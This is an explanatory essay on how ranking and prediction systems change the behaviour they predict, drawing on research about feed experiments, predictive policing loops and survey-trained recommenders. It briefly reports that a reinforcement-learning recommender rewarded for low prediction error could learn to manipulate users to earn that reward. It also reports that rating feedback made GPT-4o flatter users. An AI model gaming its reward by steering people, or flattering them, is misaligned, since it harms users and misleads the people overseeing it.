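Of all predictions from 0 to 1, the stable one has the highest error after launch. A prediction of 1 gives the post the best position, where 80% of viewers click, and a prediction of 0 gives it the worst, where 20% click. Both make behaviour more uniform, and therefore easier to predict, than an even split. An offline test on the current log would reject both predictions, but a team that chose by the error after launch would pick one of them, for reasons unrelated to whether people like the post.

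*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that even when retraining converges, the only stable model can be the worst possible one, by an arbitrarily large margin. When clicks are predicted with squared error, this becomes possible once the sensitivity exceeds 0.5.

When the outcome responds less strongly to the prediction, an optimal model predicts a probability more extreme than the true one. Perdomo and colleagues use as an example a biased coin whose bias grows with the prediction. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 + 0.3θ and the model predicts 0.5 + θ, where θ is the model's parameter, the stable model predicts 64.3%, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 75%, but the coin lands heads only 67.5% of the time. Its expected squared error is still lower, at 0.225 compared with 0.230, because the higher prediction moves the coin further from an even chance and makes each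 flip easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues also limit how far apart a stable model and an optimal one can be. For clicks and squared error, the limit equals the sensitivity. In the click example the limit is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.5, so the limit is too large to be reassuring. With a sensitivity of 0.05, a stable prediction would be within 0.05 of an optimal one, and a company could retrain without worrying much about the difference. Companies with more power over people can steer them further, so the limit is more reassuring for a small shop than for a dominant platform.

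### Calibrated predictions that explain nothing

The 1954 theorem showed that a published prediction can still come true, but gave no way to find one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can find such predictions efficiently, however people respond, by choosing at random among several models. These predictions can be calibrated both overall and within many groups at once, such as new users and people who open the app at night. Someone who saw only the predictions and outcomes might conclude that the model was not influencing anyone.

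He then shows that such predictions may be worthless. In his example, an event's probability stays close to the forecast p. It is p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. Every forecast is therefore off by 0.01. But a forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it has an average forecast equal to the average outcome, and passes any calibration test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike.

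These forecasts are always about 50%, so they don't help predict when the event will happen. They explain none of the variance, and their squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time, and a forecast of 1 would make it happen 99% of the time. Either forecast would have a squared error of only 0.01.

Few real events depend this strongly on their forecast, so the example shows what can happen when forecasts are calibrated, not what usually happens. It also shows a weakness of minimising error. If the event is a patient's recovery, forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same squared error, even though almost everybody dies with one and almost everybody lives with the other. Builders can choose a loss that rewards the outcome they want instead of forecast accuracy, as Perdomo notes, but they then have to decide which outcome they want.

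### Pushing people towards their predictions

In the click example, the company steers people without meaning to. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) considers a platform that does so deliberately, to make its predictions look good. A ride-sharing company wants to sell an insurer risk scores for drivers, and they agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the app while driving. The company predicts this for a sample of drivers a week ahead and gives the insurer the predictions. During the week, it sends more notifications to drivers with high predicted use and fewer to those with low predicted use. This pushes the drivers' behaviour towards the predictions, so the insurer is impressed when it compares the two at the end of the week.

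Shmueli and Tafti work out where the improvement comes from. For drivers with the same recorded features, the expected squared error is normally

σ² + bias² + variance

Here σ² is the variation between drivers that no model could predict from those features. Bias is the drivers' true average minus the model's average prediction, and variance is how much the prediction would change with different training data. If the notifications change average behaviour by an amount c, the error becomes

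σ̃² + (c + bias)² + variance

where σ̃² is the variation that remains under the notifications. Suppose, with invented numbers, that certain drivers use the app for 10% of their driving time but the model predicts 16%, a bias of −6 points. With σ² at 25 and a negligible variance, the expected squared error is 25 + 36 = 61. If notifications raise usage by 6 points, it falls to 25. The model is as bad as before, and the drivers are in more danger.

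The insurer would have trouble noticing the manipulation. Its A/B tests would not reveal it, because random assignment puts similar numbers of manipulated drivers in both groups and the effect cancels out. A loss of accuracy on drivers outside the original sample would be a better warning, though ordinary distribution shift can cause the same loss.

Shmueli and Tafti offer no evidence that any platform has done this, but they point out that it could happen without anyone planning it. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. If engineers reward it for small prediction errors and let it choose what users see, changing users' behaviour is one way to earn the reward.

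### Test users who respond differently from everyone else

Companies usually try a model on some users before launching it for everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, ICML 2026) studies what such a trial can establish when predictions affect the people in it, the wider population or both. In the worst case, the predictions cause people in the trial to behave as predicted but cause the wider population to behave differently.

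Suppose a routing app recommends a side road and predicts that the trip will take ten minutes. Fifty test users follow the advice, too few to slow one another down, and the trip takes ten minutes. After the launch, 5,000 drivers get the same advice and the trip takes twenty-five. More trips by the fifty test users would still have taken ten minutes, so collecting more data from the trial would not have corrected the prediction.

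Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on a model's error in the whole population. These limits hold even in this worst case, as long as responses are continuous, and they depend on the sample's size and the share of it that responds to the predictions. If 300 of 1,000 test drivers change their route, that share is 0.3, and the company can use it as an estimate for everyone else.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate these limits on error with German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. Many job centres predict who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time and offer those people training. If the training works, it changes the outcome that the centres want to predict. The more people they assign to training, the weaker the guarantee that a model tested in some centres will work in the rest. A job centre therefore has to accept less certainty about its model to have a larger effect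 on people's lives. The limits describe the worst case, so the real error may be much smaller. Retraining on a sample that has already responded to predictions can also tighten the limits.

### Sudden jumps and lasting effects

The retraining theorem assumes that slightly different models produce slightly different data. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the early restrictions on how predictions affect people "patently false in practice", because institutions often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

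Suppose a hospital phones every patient whose predicted chance of readmission is at least 0.5. The calls always prevent readmission, and every patient who isn't called is readmitted. No prediction then comes true, and retraining makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever, as in an example by Perdomo and colleagues. Even when outcomes respond to predictions without jumps, a strong response can make a stable model hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that just beyond the theorem's limit, finding one can be as hard as solving a class of problems that certainly have solutions but that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

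Choosing at random among several models avoids both difficulties. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that a random mix of the models produced by many standard training methods is close to stable, however people respond to the predictions. The hospital could predict 0.5 for a random half of its patients and 0.49 for the rest. Half of all the patients would return, and no single prediction would have fitted the resulting records noticeably better.

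Each step of this method requires a launch, and Farina and Perdomo estimate that a large platform may manage only a few dozen a year. Their newer method needs roughly d × log(1/δ) launches, where d is the number of adjustable numbers in the model and δ is the shortfall from stability the company will accept. Ignoring constants, that is about 70 launches for ten adjustable numbers and a shortfall of 0.001. A neural network with billions of adjustable numbers would need far more launches than any platform could make, and the proof also assumes a loss with a simpler shape than such networks have.

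Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that people in the original framework respond to every model as if it were the first one launched. The ads blindness that Google measured contradicts this assumption, because it depends on what people saw in the past. In a feed, a year of promoted gossip might make viewers like gossip more. If the unpromoted click rate in the example rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the stable prediction would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and going back to the old model would not restore the old behaviour.

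Researchers have extended the framework so that the next distribution depends on the previous one as well as on the model, and Farina and Perdomo's result about random choice still holds in that case. But a model that is stable after people's tastes have changed may be far from what they would have wanted at the start.

### Whether performativity is a fault

In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue that performativity is the basic condition of applied machine learning, and object that this research treats it as a technical challenge to be solved. Governments and public services predict things in order to act on them, so a prediction that changed nothing would be pointless. De Unánue and Sobrino want institutions to keep watching and adjusting their systems instead of looking for an equilibrium, and to judge a model by whether it produces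 the desired effects better than what the organisation did before.

The hospital example supports their view. If the model predicts 0.5 for every patient and the hospital phones them all, nobody comes back. The model is badly calibrated by the usual measures, since it predicted that half of the patients would return, but no other use of the phone calls would help patients more. The random mixture is almost stable, but half of the patients return to hospital under it.

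To credit the calls under their standard, the hospital still has to answer a causal question, which is how many patients would have returned without them. The distribution map describes this kind of comparison between models. De Unánue and Sobrino leave the people with a stake in the system to decide whose desired effects count, which is easier to arrange for a public service than for a feed whose owner sets the ranking weights.

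Fybish and Susnjak report a similar dispute over performativity, the effect a prediction has on its own outcome. One side thinks this effect can be useful, and the other wants to model people's responses and correct for them. Khosrowi, who distinguishes these views, finds neither satisfactory, because builders who welcome the effect may let their values shape a model until nobody trusts its forecasts, and those who remove it may lose its benefits.

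A hospital can predict each patient's risk of readmission both with a follow-up call and without one. The difference shows whom a call would help, and acting on the prediction no longer makes it wrong. A feed could likewise predict an item's click rate at each position. Both methods need records in which similar people received different treatment, so the hospital would sometimes have to decide at random whether to call.

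## Measuring how far a system changes its own data

Random assignment of this kind can also show how much a feed changes the people who use it. Any company that retrains on its own log needs to know this, because repeated retraining may never produce a stable model if people respond strongly enough. A feed may change a viewer's opinions or the accounts she follows. She may hold back a like because she knows the feed will use it. Other people's likes may change the order of the posts she sees, and writers may change what they post. Researchers have good evidence for some of these effects and little more than plausible arguments for others.

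### X's feed switched on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this setting without the company's help. The researchers paid American users to spend about seven weeks of that summer on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm off and switching it on.

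| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Chance would rarely produce the differences in the middle column but could easily produce those on the right. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side. The shift in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

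Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The estimated effect of switching it off was 0.02 in the same direction. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.04, so the data rule out a reversal similar in size to the original shift.

Gauthier and colleagues think people's follow lists help explain the difference. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. The researchers later examined people's chronological feeds and found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had left it off. (The margin of error is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points.) People who followed the activists will keep seeing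 their posts after turning the algorithm off.

People's follow lists already reflect some of the algorithm's earlier choices, so their behaviour on a chronological feed doesn't show what they would do if the algorithm had never existed. X also uses follows both to gather candidate posts and as a label, so the effect enters its data twice.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. The researchers randomly assigned people to a feed for the summer, but people had chosen their earlier feed themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently.

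### Why Facebook and Instagram gave another answer

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) had already switched off the algorithm for a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users, giving them chronological feeds during the 2020 American election. They found that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Those on Facebook also saw less uncivil content. The change had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes or on polarisation.

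The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Guess and colleagues tested only the removal of the algorithm, and removing it had no political effect in the X experiment either. If people keep following the accounts they found through an algorithm, an experiment that removes the algorithm will miss much of its influence. Leaving a platform altogether cuts people off from those accounts too, and Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation.

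Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its feed to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so the experiment compared the chronological feed partly with an unusual version of the algorithm. This objection matters most for conclusions about misinformation, and it can't explain why removal had no effect on X.

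The platforms, years and questions also differed. Neither experiment found a change in partisanship or hostility between parties, which rarely move much in a few weeks. The effects on X appeared in opinions about current events. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* suggests, in its introduction to an interview with Guess, that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation. The X experiment is consistent with that, but it gives less support to the broader view that feed algorithms have no political effects.

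### People who act with the next recommendation in mind

People may also change what they do because they know a system is learning from it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), using a music player they had built. They analysed data from 657 people, who each listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose every song at random, so nobody's actions affected what they heard.

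The researchers varied only what they told people. They led half to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half to believe the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, they told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing about how it worked.

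People who had heard that likes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs, while those who had heard that listening time mattered rated 6.4. People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. Since everyone's songs came from the same random pool, a model would learn different rates for the same music depending on which group's data it was trained on.

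Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who were told about listening time gave three fewer likes and dislikes than people who were told nothing, although neither set of instructions mentioned likes. Their theory is that people adapt in order to get better recommendations. If so, information about what counts should matter most to people who expect recommendations, but the researchers found no clear sign of this. Some people may have followed the hint without trying to influence their recommendations.

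Many participants said they did such things outside the experiment. One often gave a thumbs-up to a mediocre song by an artist they otherwise loved, so that the artist's songs would keep appearing. Another kept several YouTube accounts so that links from friends would not affect their recommendations. The researchers estimated that about 47% clearly act this way. The figure is rough, because they had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times and the results varied a great deal.

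This makes live tests harder to interpret. If a new ranker draws more likes, people may prefer its choices, or they may be working harder to correct them. X has published its ranking weights, so users can see that copying a link counts for much more than a like. If they copy links because of that extra weight, copying becomes a worse guide to their interest.

### When the most active readers set the order

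Some people like and share far more than others, so a ranking that counts likes and shares gives them more influence. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) studied this with lists of ten news articles about one event, from outlets ranging from the extreme left to the extreme right. In the first experiment, 432 Americans saw lists in random order, chose one article from each and said whether they would like or share it. About half of the people with extreme views said they would, compared with 30–40% of the rest.

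In the second experiment, the choices of 1,534 people changed the order in which later participants saw the articles. Under a neutral rule, everyone shared one ranking and each click gave an article one point. Under an engagement rule, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers had separate rankings, and a like or share added another 100 points. A click is then worth an average of 51 points if the reader likes or shares half of what they read, and 36 if they do so 35% of the time.

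The table gives each kind of article's average position, where 1 is the top of the list:

| Article's politics | Neutral rule, all readers | Engagement rule, left-leaning readers | Engagement rule, right-leaning readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | 6.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| Moderate left | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Moderate right | 6.7 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Extreme right | 7.7 | 8.7 | 3.2 |

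Under the engagement rule, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. Centrist readers, whose rankings did not depend on anyone else's activity, did not significantly change what they read. The experiment is therefore evidence that people with extreme views affect what moderates on their own side see, but not that they affect what everyone sees. People with extreme views were also not a small minority in this experiment, since participants' views on these topics clustered towards the extremes.

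The engagement rule also made two changes at once, separating the rankings and adding a bonus for likes and shares. In simulations, the researchers found that the separation mattered more, but they did not test either change alone with real readers.

Each reader's choice affected the next reader's list, so the clicks within one run were not independent. The researchers ran each rule only three times per topic. With three runs against three, even a perfect separation between the rules would arise by chance one time in twenty. They got the same pattern of significant results when they grouped clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, which answers part of this objection.

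### Whether ranking changes what people post

The experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram changed what some users saw but did not test whether ranking alters what people write. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that research on beliefs misses this second effect. Ranking spreads some messages more than others, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes for everyone. Ranking could therefore do serious harm even if it hardly changed any one reader's mind in the short term.

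*From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reviews research on how likes shape what users share. It reports that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts earn likes, even when the posts are inaccurate, and that sharing them can become a habit. But users could also learn this from likes in a chronological feed, so the research does not establish that ranking has changed the supply of posts.

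Readers' own tastes may explain some of the engagement with lower-quality news. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low quality news* compares seven platforms and finds that a user's posts of lower-quality news drew more engagement on average than the same user's posts of higher-quality news. This pattern held even on platforms without a ranking algorithm, so engagement ranking did not create it, though it may strengthen it.

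Munger, writing about the experiments on Meta's platforms, thinks social media has by far its largest effect through the feedback audiences give to people who post. He bases this on his own model of supply and demand, not on a measurement.

Clementson's claim about supply is therefore still mostly conjecture. X could test it by choosing some authors at random and ignoring predicted replies when it ranks their posts, then checking after several months whether they write fewer provocations than other authors. The test might understate the effect because authors copy one another.

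### Patrols that produce their own records

A system can also change its data without changing anyone's behaviour. Police learn about some crimes from residents and discover others on patrol. If software sends patrols to the districts with the most recorded crime, officers will discover more crime there, and the records will seem to confirm the prediction.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts. Each red ball stands for a crime recorded in district A, and each black ball for one recorded in district B. Every morning, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

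If the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of black balls still settles at some value, but that value is random. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so nobody can tell from the records, however long they run, that the districts have the same rate.

Now suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If s is the current share of black balls, the chance that the next new ball is black is

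0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s))

This is 0.524 when s is 0.5, and 0.908 when s is 0.9. It is always higher than s, so the share of black balls tends to grow. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the urn model the officer eventually goes only to B, although B has barely more crime.

But it can take an extremely long time to approach that limit. If we ignore chance and start with ten balls of each colour, the formula implies that black balls reach 90% only after about 350 billion recorded crimes. In practice, luck in the early draws would matter far more for two districts this similar.

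The process is much faster when the crime rates differ more and the system discards old records. In simulations with data from Oakland, California, the researchers gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of being removed each day. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to one of two districts, but over 1,000 simulated days the share sent there moved towards 100%.

Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they arrive from both districts wherever the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and residents report crime in proportion to its true rate, the share of patrols in B settles where

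s = 0.11(1 + s) / (0.11(1 + s) + 0.10(2 − s))

The solution is 53.6%, close to the correct share of 52.4%. The same calculation gives 59.9% for the Oakland pair, where the correct share is 56.7%. The loop is therefore likely to be worst for offences that residents rarely report, which probably include drug use.

### Correcting the patrol records

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple correction. When the officer discovers a crime, someone draws a second ball, and the urn gains a new one only if the second ball's colour differs from the first. The more often patrols visit a district, the more of its discovered crimes the system discards. Here is the expected result for 100 days on which 90% of patrols go to B:

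| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Days patrolled | 10 | 90 |
| Crimes discovered | 1 | 9.9 |
| Chance of keeping each record | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Records kept | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The records kept are in the ratio 1 to 1.1, the true ratio of the crime rates. This works like dividing clicks by their propensity, except that the system discards records instead of reweighting them. Reports from residents don't need this correction, because they don't depend on where the officer went.

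A police force could filter its records this way without access to the software's internal workings. The researchers tested the filter in simulations of PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles and other cities had used. With the filter, the predictions varied around the correct shares but remained noisy.

The correction assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more readily in one district, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime there. The correction also has no discoveries to keep from a district that gets no patrols. The study uses a model and simulations, so it does not measure how much any real police force's software distorted its records.

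### Keeping some people off the system

The most direct way to measure a system's effect on its data is with a random holdout group that doesn't use the system. The experiments on follow lists suggest that this group should consist of new users, because some of the system's effects persist in people who have already used it. A company could randomly assign some new accounts to start with a chronological feed, which would also prevent people from choosing their own group.

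Even new users are exposed to the system's effects on other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of posts would be provocations if the platform had never ranked by engagement. Authors respond to ranking by writing more of them, and the share rises to 14%. The ranked feed also selects provocations more often, so they make up 20% of what its users see, compared with 14% for the group without ranking. The experiment measures an effect of 6 percentage points, although the total effect is 10.

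Researchers call this interference, because the treatment of some people affects others. One remedy is to randomise whole communities that have little contact with each other. Music Lab's eight worlds were separated in a similar way. But a platform with millions of users may have only a few dozen communities that are separate enough, and an experiment with so few units can detect only large effects.

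### Shuffling the results

When engineers randomly reorder items to estimate propensities, they measure a narrower effect, that of an item's position. *Refining Recency Search Results with User Click Feedback* (2011) describes a test on a small share of a commercial search engine's traffic, in which engineers shuffled the top four results and collected 399,880 search sessions. A milder method swaps only neighbouring results, so no result moves far. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* reports a three-month trial of this method on a search engine for scientific papers, covering 44,399 queries.

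Both methods measure responses to a single page and miss what people learn over time. Demsyn-Jones proposes that visitors to a marketplace adapt to its ranking. If the top results are usually good, people learn to trust them and will click on a poor result that an experiment places there. If the marketplace shuffled its results every day, that trust would fade and position would probably matter less. A small test therefore measures the effect of position among people used to the normal ranking.

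### The performative power of a search engine

Performative power is a measure of how much a company could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Given the current algorithm and a set of alternatives, it is

the largest value, over all alternatives a, of (1/n) × Σ E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|

Here q is one of n searches, z₀(q) is the outcome under the current algorithm, and zₐ(q) is the outcome under the alternative. The outcome could be 1 if the person clicks a particular result and 0 if not. If people had fixed preferences and ignored the layout, performative power would be zero.

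Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much Google's ranking of search results affects what users click, working from outside the company. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random, and over five months the researchers collected about 57,000 queries. When the extension moved Google's first result down one place, clicks on it fell by 42%. When it moved the result down two places, clicks fell by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, the drop averaged 66%.

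Suppose people normally click on the first result in 40% of searches. A 42% fall would lower this to 23.2%, a drop of 16.8 percentage points, so Google's performative power over that result is at least 0.168. It could be higher, because the extension tested only a few arrangements and Google could choose a more drastic one.

The researchers chose these arrangements to resemble a real dispute. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Google had moved rival services down its results, often by several places, while displaying its own in prominent boxes.

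The measure depends heavily on how common the outcome is. *Performative Power* (2022) applies it to earlier research on search advertising, where moving an ad from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing. Because people rarely click on ads, this small absolute change is a 21% increase.

The extension works without a platform's cooperation, but it covers a small group of people and changes their pages one search at a time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that the effect of position gives a lower limit on performative power only if one person's treatment doesn't affect another's behaviour. A shop would hardly notice that 80 people saw it one place lower. If Google moved the shop down for everyone, the shop might lose the reviews and links that bring in other customers, which would make the full effect larger than the experiment suggests. The shop might also cut its prices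 or buy advertisements to win those customers back, which would make the effect smaller.

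## Replacing or supplementing past actions as labels

Experiments that vary a post's position can show a company how much its ranking affects clicks, but not whether clicks are worth predicting. A company that finds recorded actions inadequate can ask people about posts and predict their answers, follow wishes that people state in advance, rank posts by their content, or stop predicting behaviour. Each option avoids some faults of recorded actions but still relies on at least one of the four assumptions behind them.

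### Training a model on survey answers

In 2011, YouTube realised that people were clicking on videos they didn't go on to watch. It added viewing time to its ranking in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20%. But people also stay up late watching videos they later regret, so YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, as it explained in 2021. It counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". YouTube's current public guide, *Recommendations*, still mentions satisfaction surveys.

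Most viewings on YouTube get no rating, so the company trains a model to predict how any viewer would rate any video. It uses the ratings that people do give as labels, and checks the predictions against held-out ratings.

A ranking system can treat a predicted answer like any other predicted action. In Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, a paper from TikTok, the answers join the weighted sum:

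score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of a survey answer) + the other terms

In the earlier example, the friend's photo scored 0.155 and the stranger's provocation scored 0.239 before any discount. Suppose a survey-trained model gives the photo a 70% chance of a "satisfied" answer and the provocation 30%. If the system multiplies these probabilities by a weight, which somebody still has to choose, and adds the results to the scores, any weight above 0.21 puts the photo first.

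On Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, Meta asks a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that takes the main ranking model's predictions as features and learns how they relate to the answers. Past actions therefore stay in the system, but as evidence about the label instead of as the label itself. Meta compared this model with the rule it had previously used to infer interest:

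| | Old rule | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos counted as matches. Always predicting "no match" would therefore have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's old rule. The new model is more accurate than both, but more than a third of the videos it identifies as matches are not matches. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlate with people's real answers at only about 0.2, while Meta's figures imply a correlation of about 0.4.

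The main technical difficulty is the shortage of answers. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" after about 0.5% of viewings, and fewer than 2% of those questions get an answer, which leaves less than one answer per 10,000 viewings. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) give the answers their own parameters in the model so that the far more plentiful clicks and likes don't swamp them. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Google use predicted ratings to decide which viewings a recommender should learn from. If the predicted chance of a good rating is below 0.75, the viewing gets no reward, however long it lasted.

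All four companies report that live results improved:

| Platform | Change in survey answers | Change in recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Kuaishou (one of two feeds tested) | Satisfied +0.93%, dissatisfied −0.65% | Time in app +0.40% |
| Google | Five stars +0.48%, one or two stars −1.89% | Likes +0.53%, dislikes −1.11% |
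| TikTok | "Inappropriate" −2.06% | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |

We would expect a model trained on survey answers to improve survey answers, so the right-hand column is more informative. Google had not used likes or dislikes to train its satisfaction model, yet likes rose and dislikes fell over more than a month. Meta's 5.2% gain is much larger than the others, and the company doesn't break it down. Companies also choose which tests to publish. Still, the results make it hard to argue that surveying people must reduce a platform's engagement.

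### Which question to ask

Meta has also published evidence that the wording of survey questions matters. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked viewers in 18 countries one of three questions right after a video, and collected between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each. They then added the answers to a model that predicts from recent behaviour whether someone will return the next day.

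| Answer added to the model | AUC, all viewers | AUC, viewers with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Was this video worth your time? | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 0.838 | 0.635 |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 0.860 | 0.700 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. When Meta ranked videos partly by predicted answers to that question for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large, and taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6%. Bakhshi and her co-authors accept that these results don't show that users benefit in the longer run.

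The question about returning suits a company that wants people to come back, but people have to forecast their own behaviour to answer it. The owner of the smart pantry could correctly say that he will return for more Doritos. If the builder wants to know what is good for the owner, "worth your time" may be the better question, even though it didn't help predict who came back.

### When satisfied people answer more often

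Few people answer surveys, and those who do may not be representative. About 2% of Google's surveys get a response, and Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), found that the response rate rises with the rating. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a response rate of about 0.6% at LinkedIn, where members actively looking for jobs answered more often than others and gave very different answers.

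Suppose satisfied viewers answer 4% of the time and everyone else answers 2% of the time. A company collects 100 answers, and 60 of them are "satisfied".

| | Satisfied | Not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 60 | 40 |
| Response rate | 4% | 2% |
| Viewers these answers stand for | 1,500 | 2,000 |

Only 1,500 of the 3,500 viewers were satisfied, or about 43%. The survey turned a minority into a majority.

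Dividing by the response rate is the same correction engineers use for position bias, and Google, TikTok and Meta all weight their survey answers in a similar way. But a company can't observe the 4% and 2% response rates, because it doesn't know how satisfied the silent viewers were. It has to estimate each person's chance of answering from recorded features, such as how many surveys she has answered before. If satisfied and dissatisfied viewers look alike in those features, the estimate for everybody will be the overall rate of 2.9%, and the weighted result will still be 60%.

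In a live test at Google, the weighted model reduced unsatisfying viewing overall compared with the unweighted one. The improvement was largest among people who seldom answer surveys, while those who answer most often did slightly worse. This is the pattern one would hope for, though it doesn't measure how much bias remains.

To find out, a company could pay a small random group to answer. If payment raised the two response rates in the example to 50% and 48%, the survey would show 44% satisfied, and the gap between 44% and 60% would reveal the problem. Without such a check, or an assumption about the people who don't answer, the 100 answers fit any true share from about 2% to 99%.

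The rule for showing a survey also affects which ratings it collects. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, to make sure the viewer has an opinion. A video that people abandon after three seconds will therefore get few bad ratings. Bakhshi and her colleagues avoided this gap by surveying people whether or not they had skipped the video, but people still can't rate videos that the ranking never showed them.

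A builder who uses survey labels also has to assume that people's immediate answers are right. The thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o flatter its users were immediate answers too. Satisfaction also doesn't measure accuracy. YouTube points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the earth is flat, so it pays people to judge the quality of information and uses their judgements to override the ratings.

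### Following wishes that people state in advance

Researchers have also built feeds based on preferences that people state before seeing any posts. According to Stanford HAI, the team that compared X users' values with their feeds has made a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the values the user reports. Epstein doesn't regard it as a cure-all and warns that such feeds could do little more than echo personal tastes.

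The earlier Twitter experiment somewhat supports this worry, since attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before when posts were ranked by stated preference. As one remedy, Epstein's team suggests favouring posts that express values people share across political divides.

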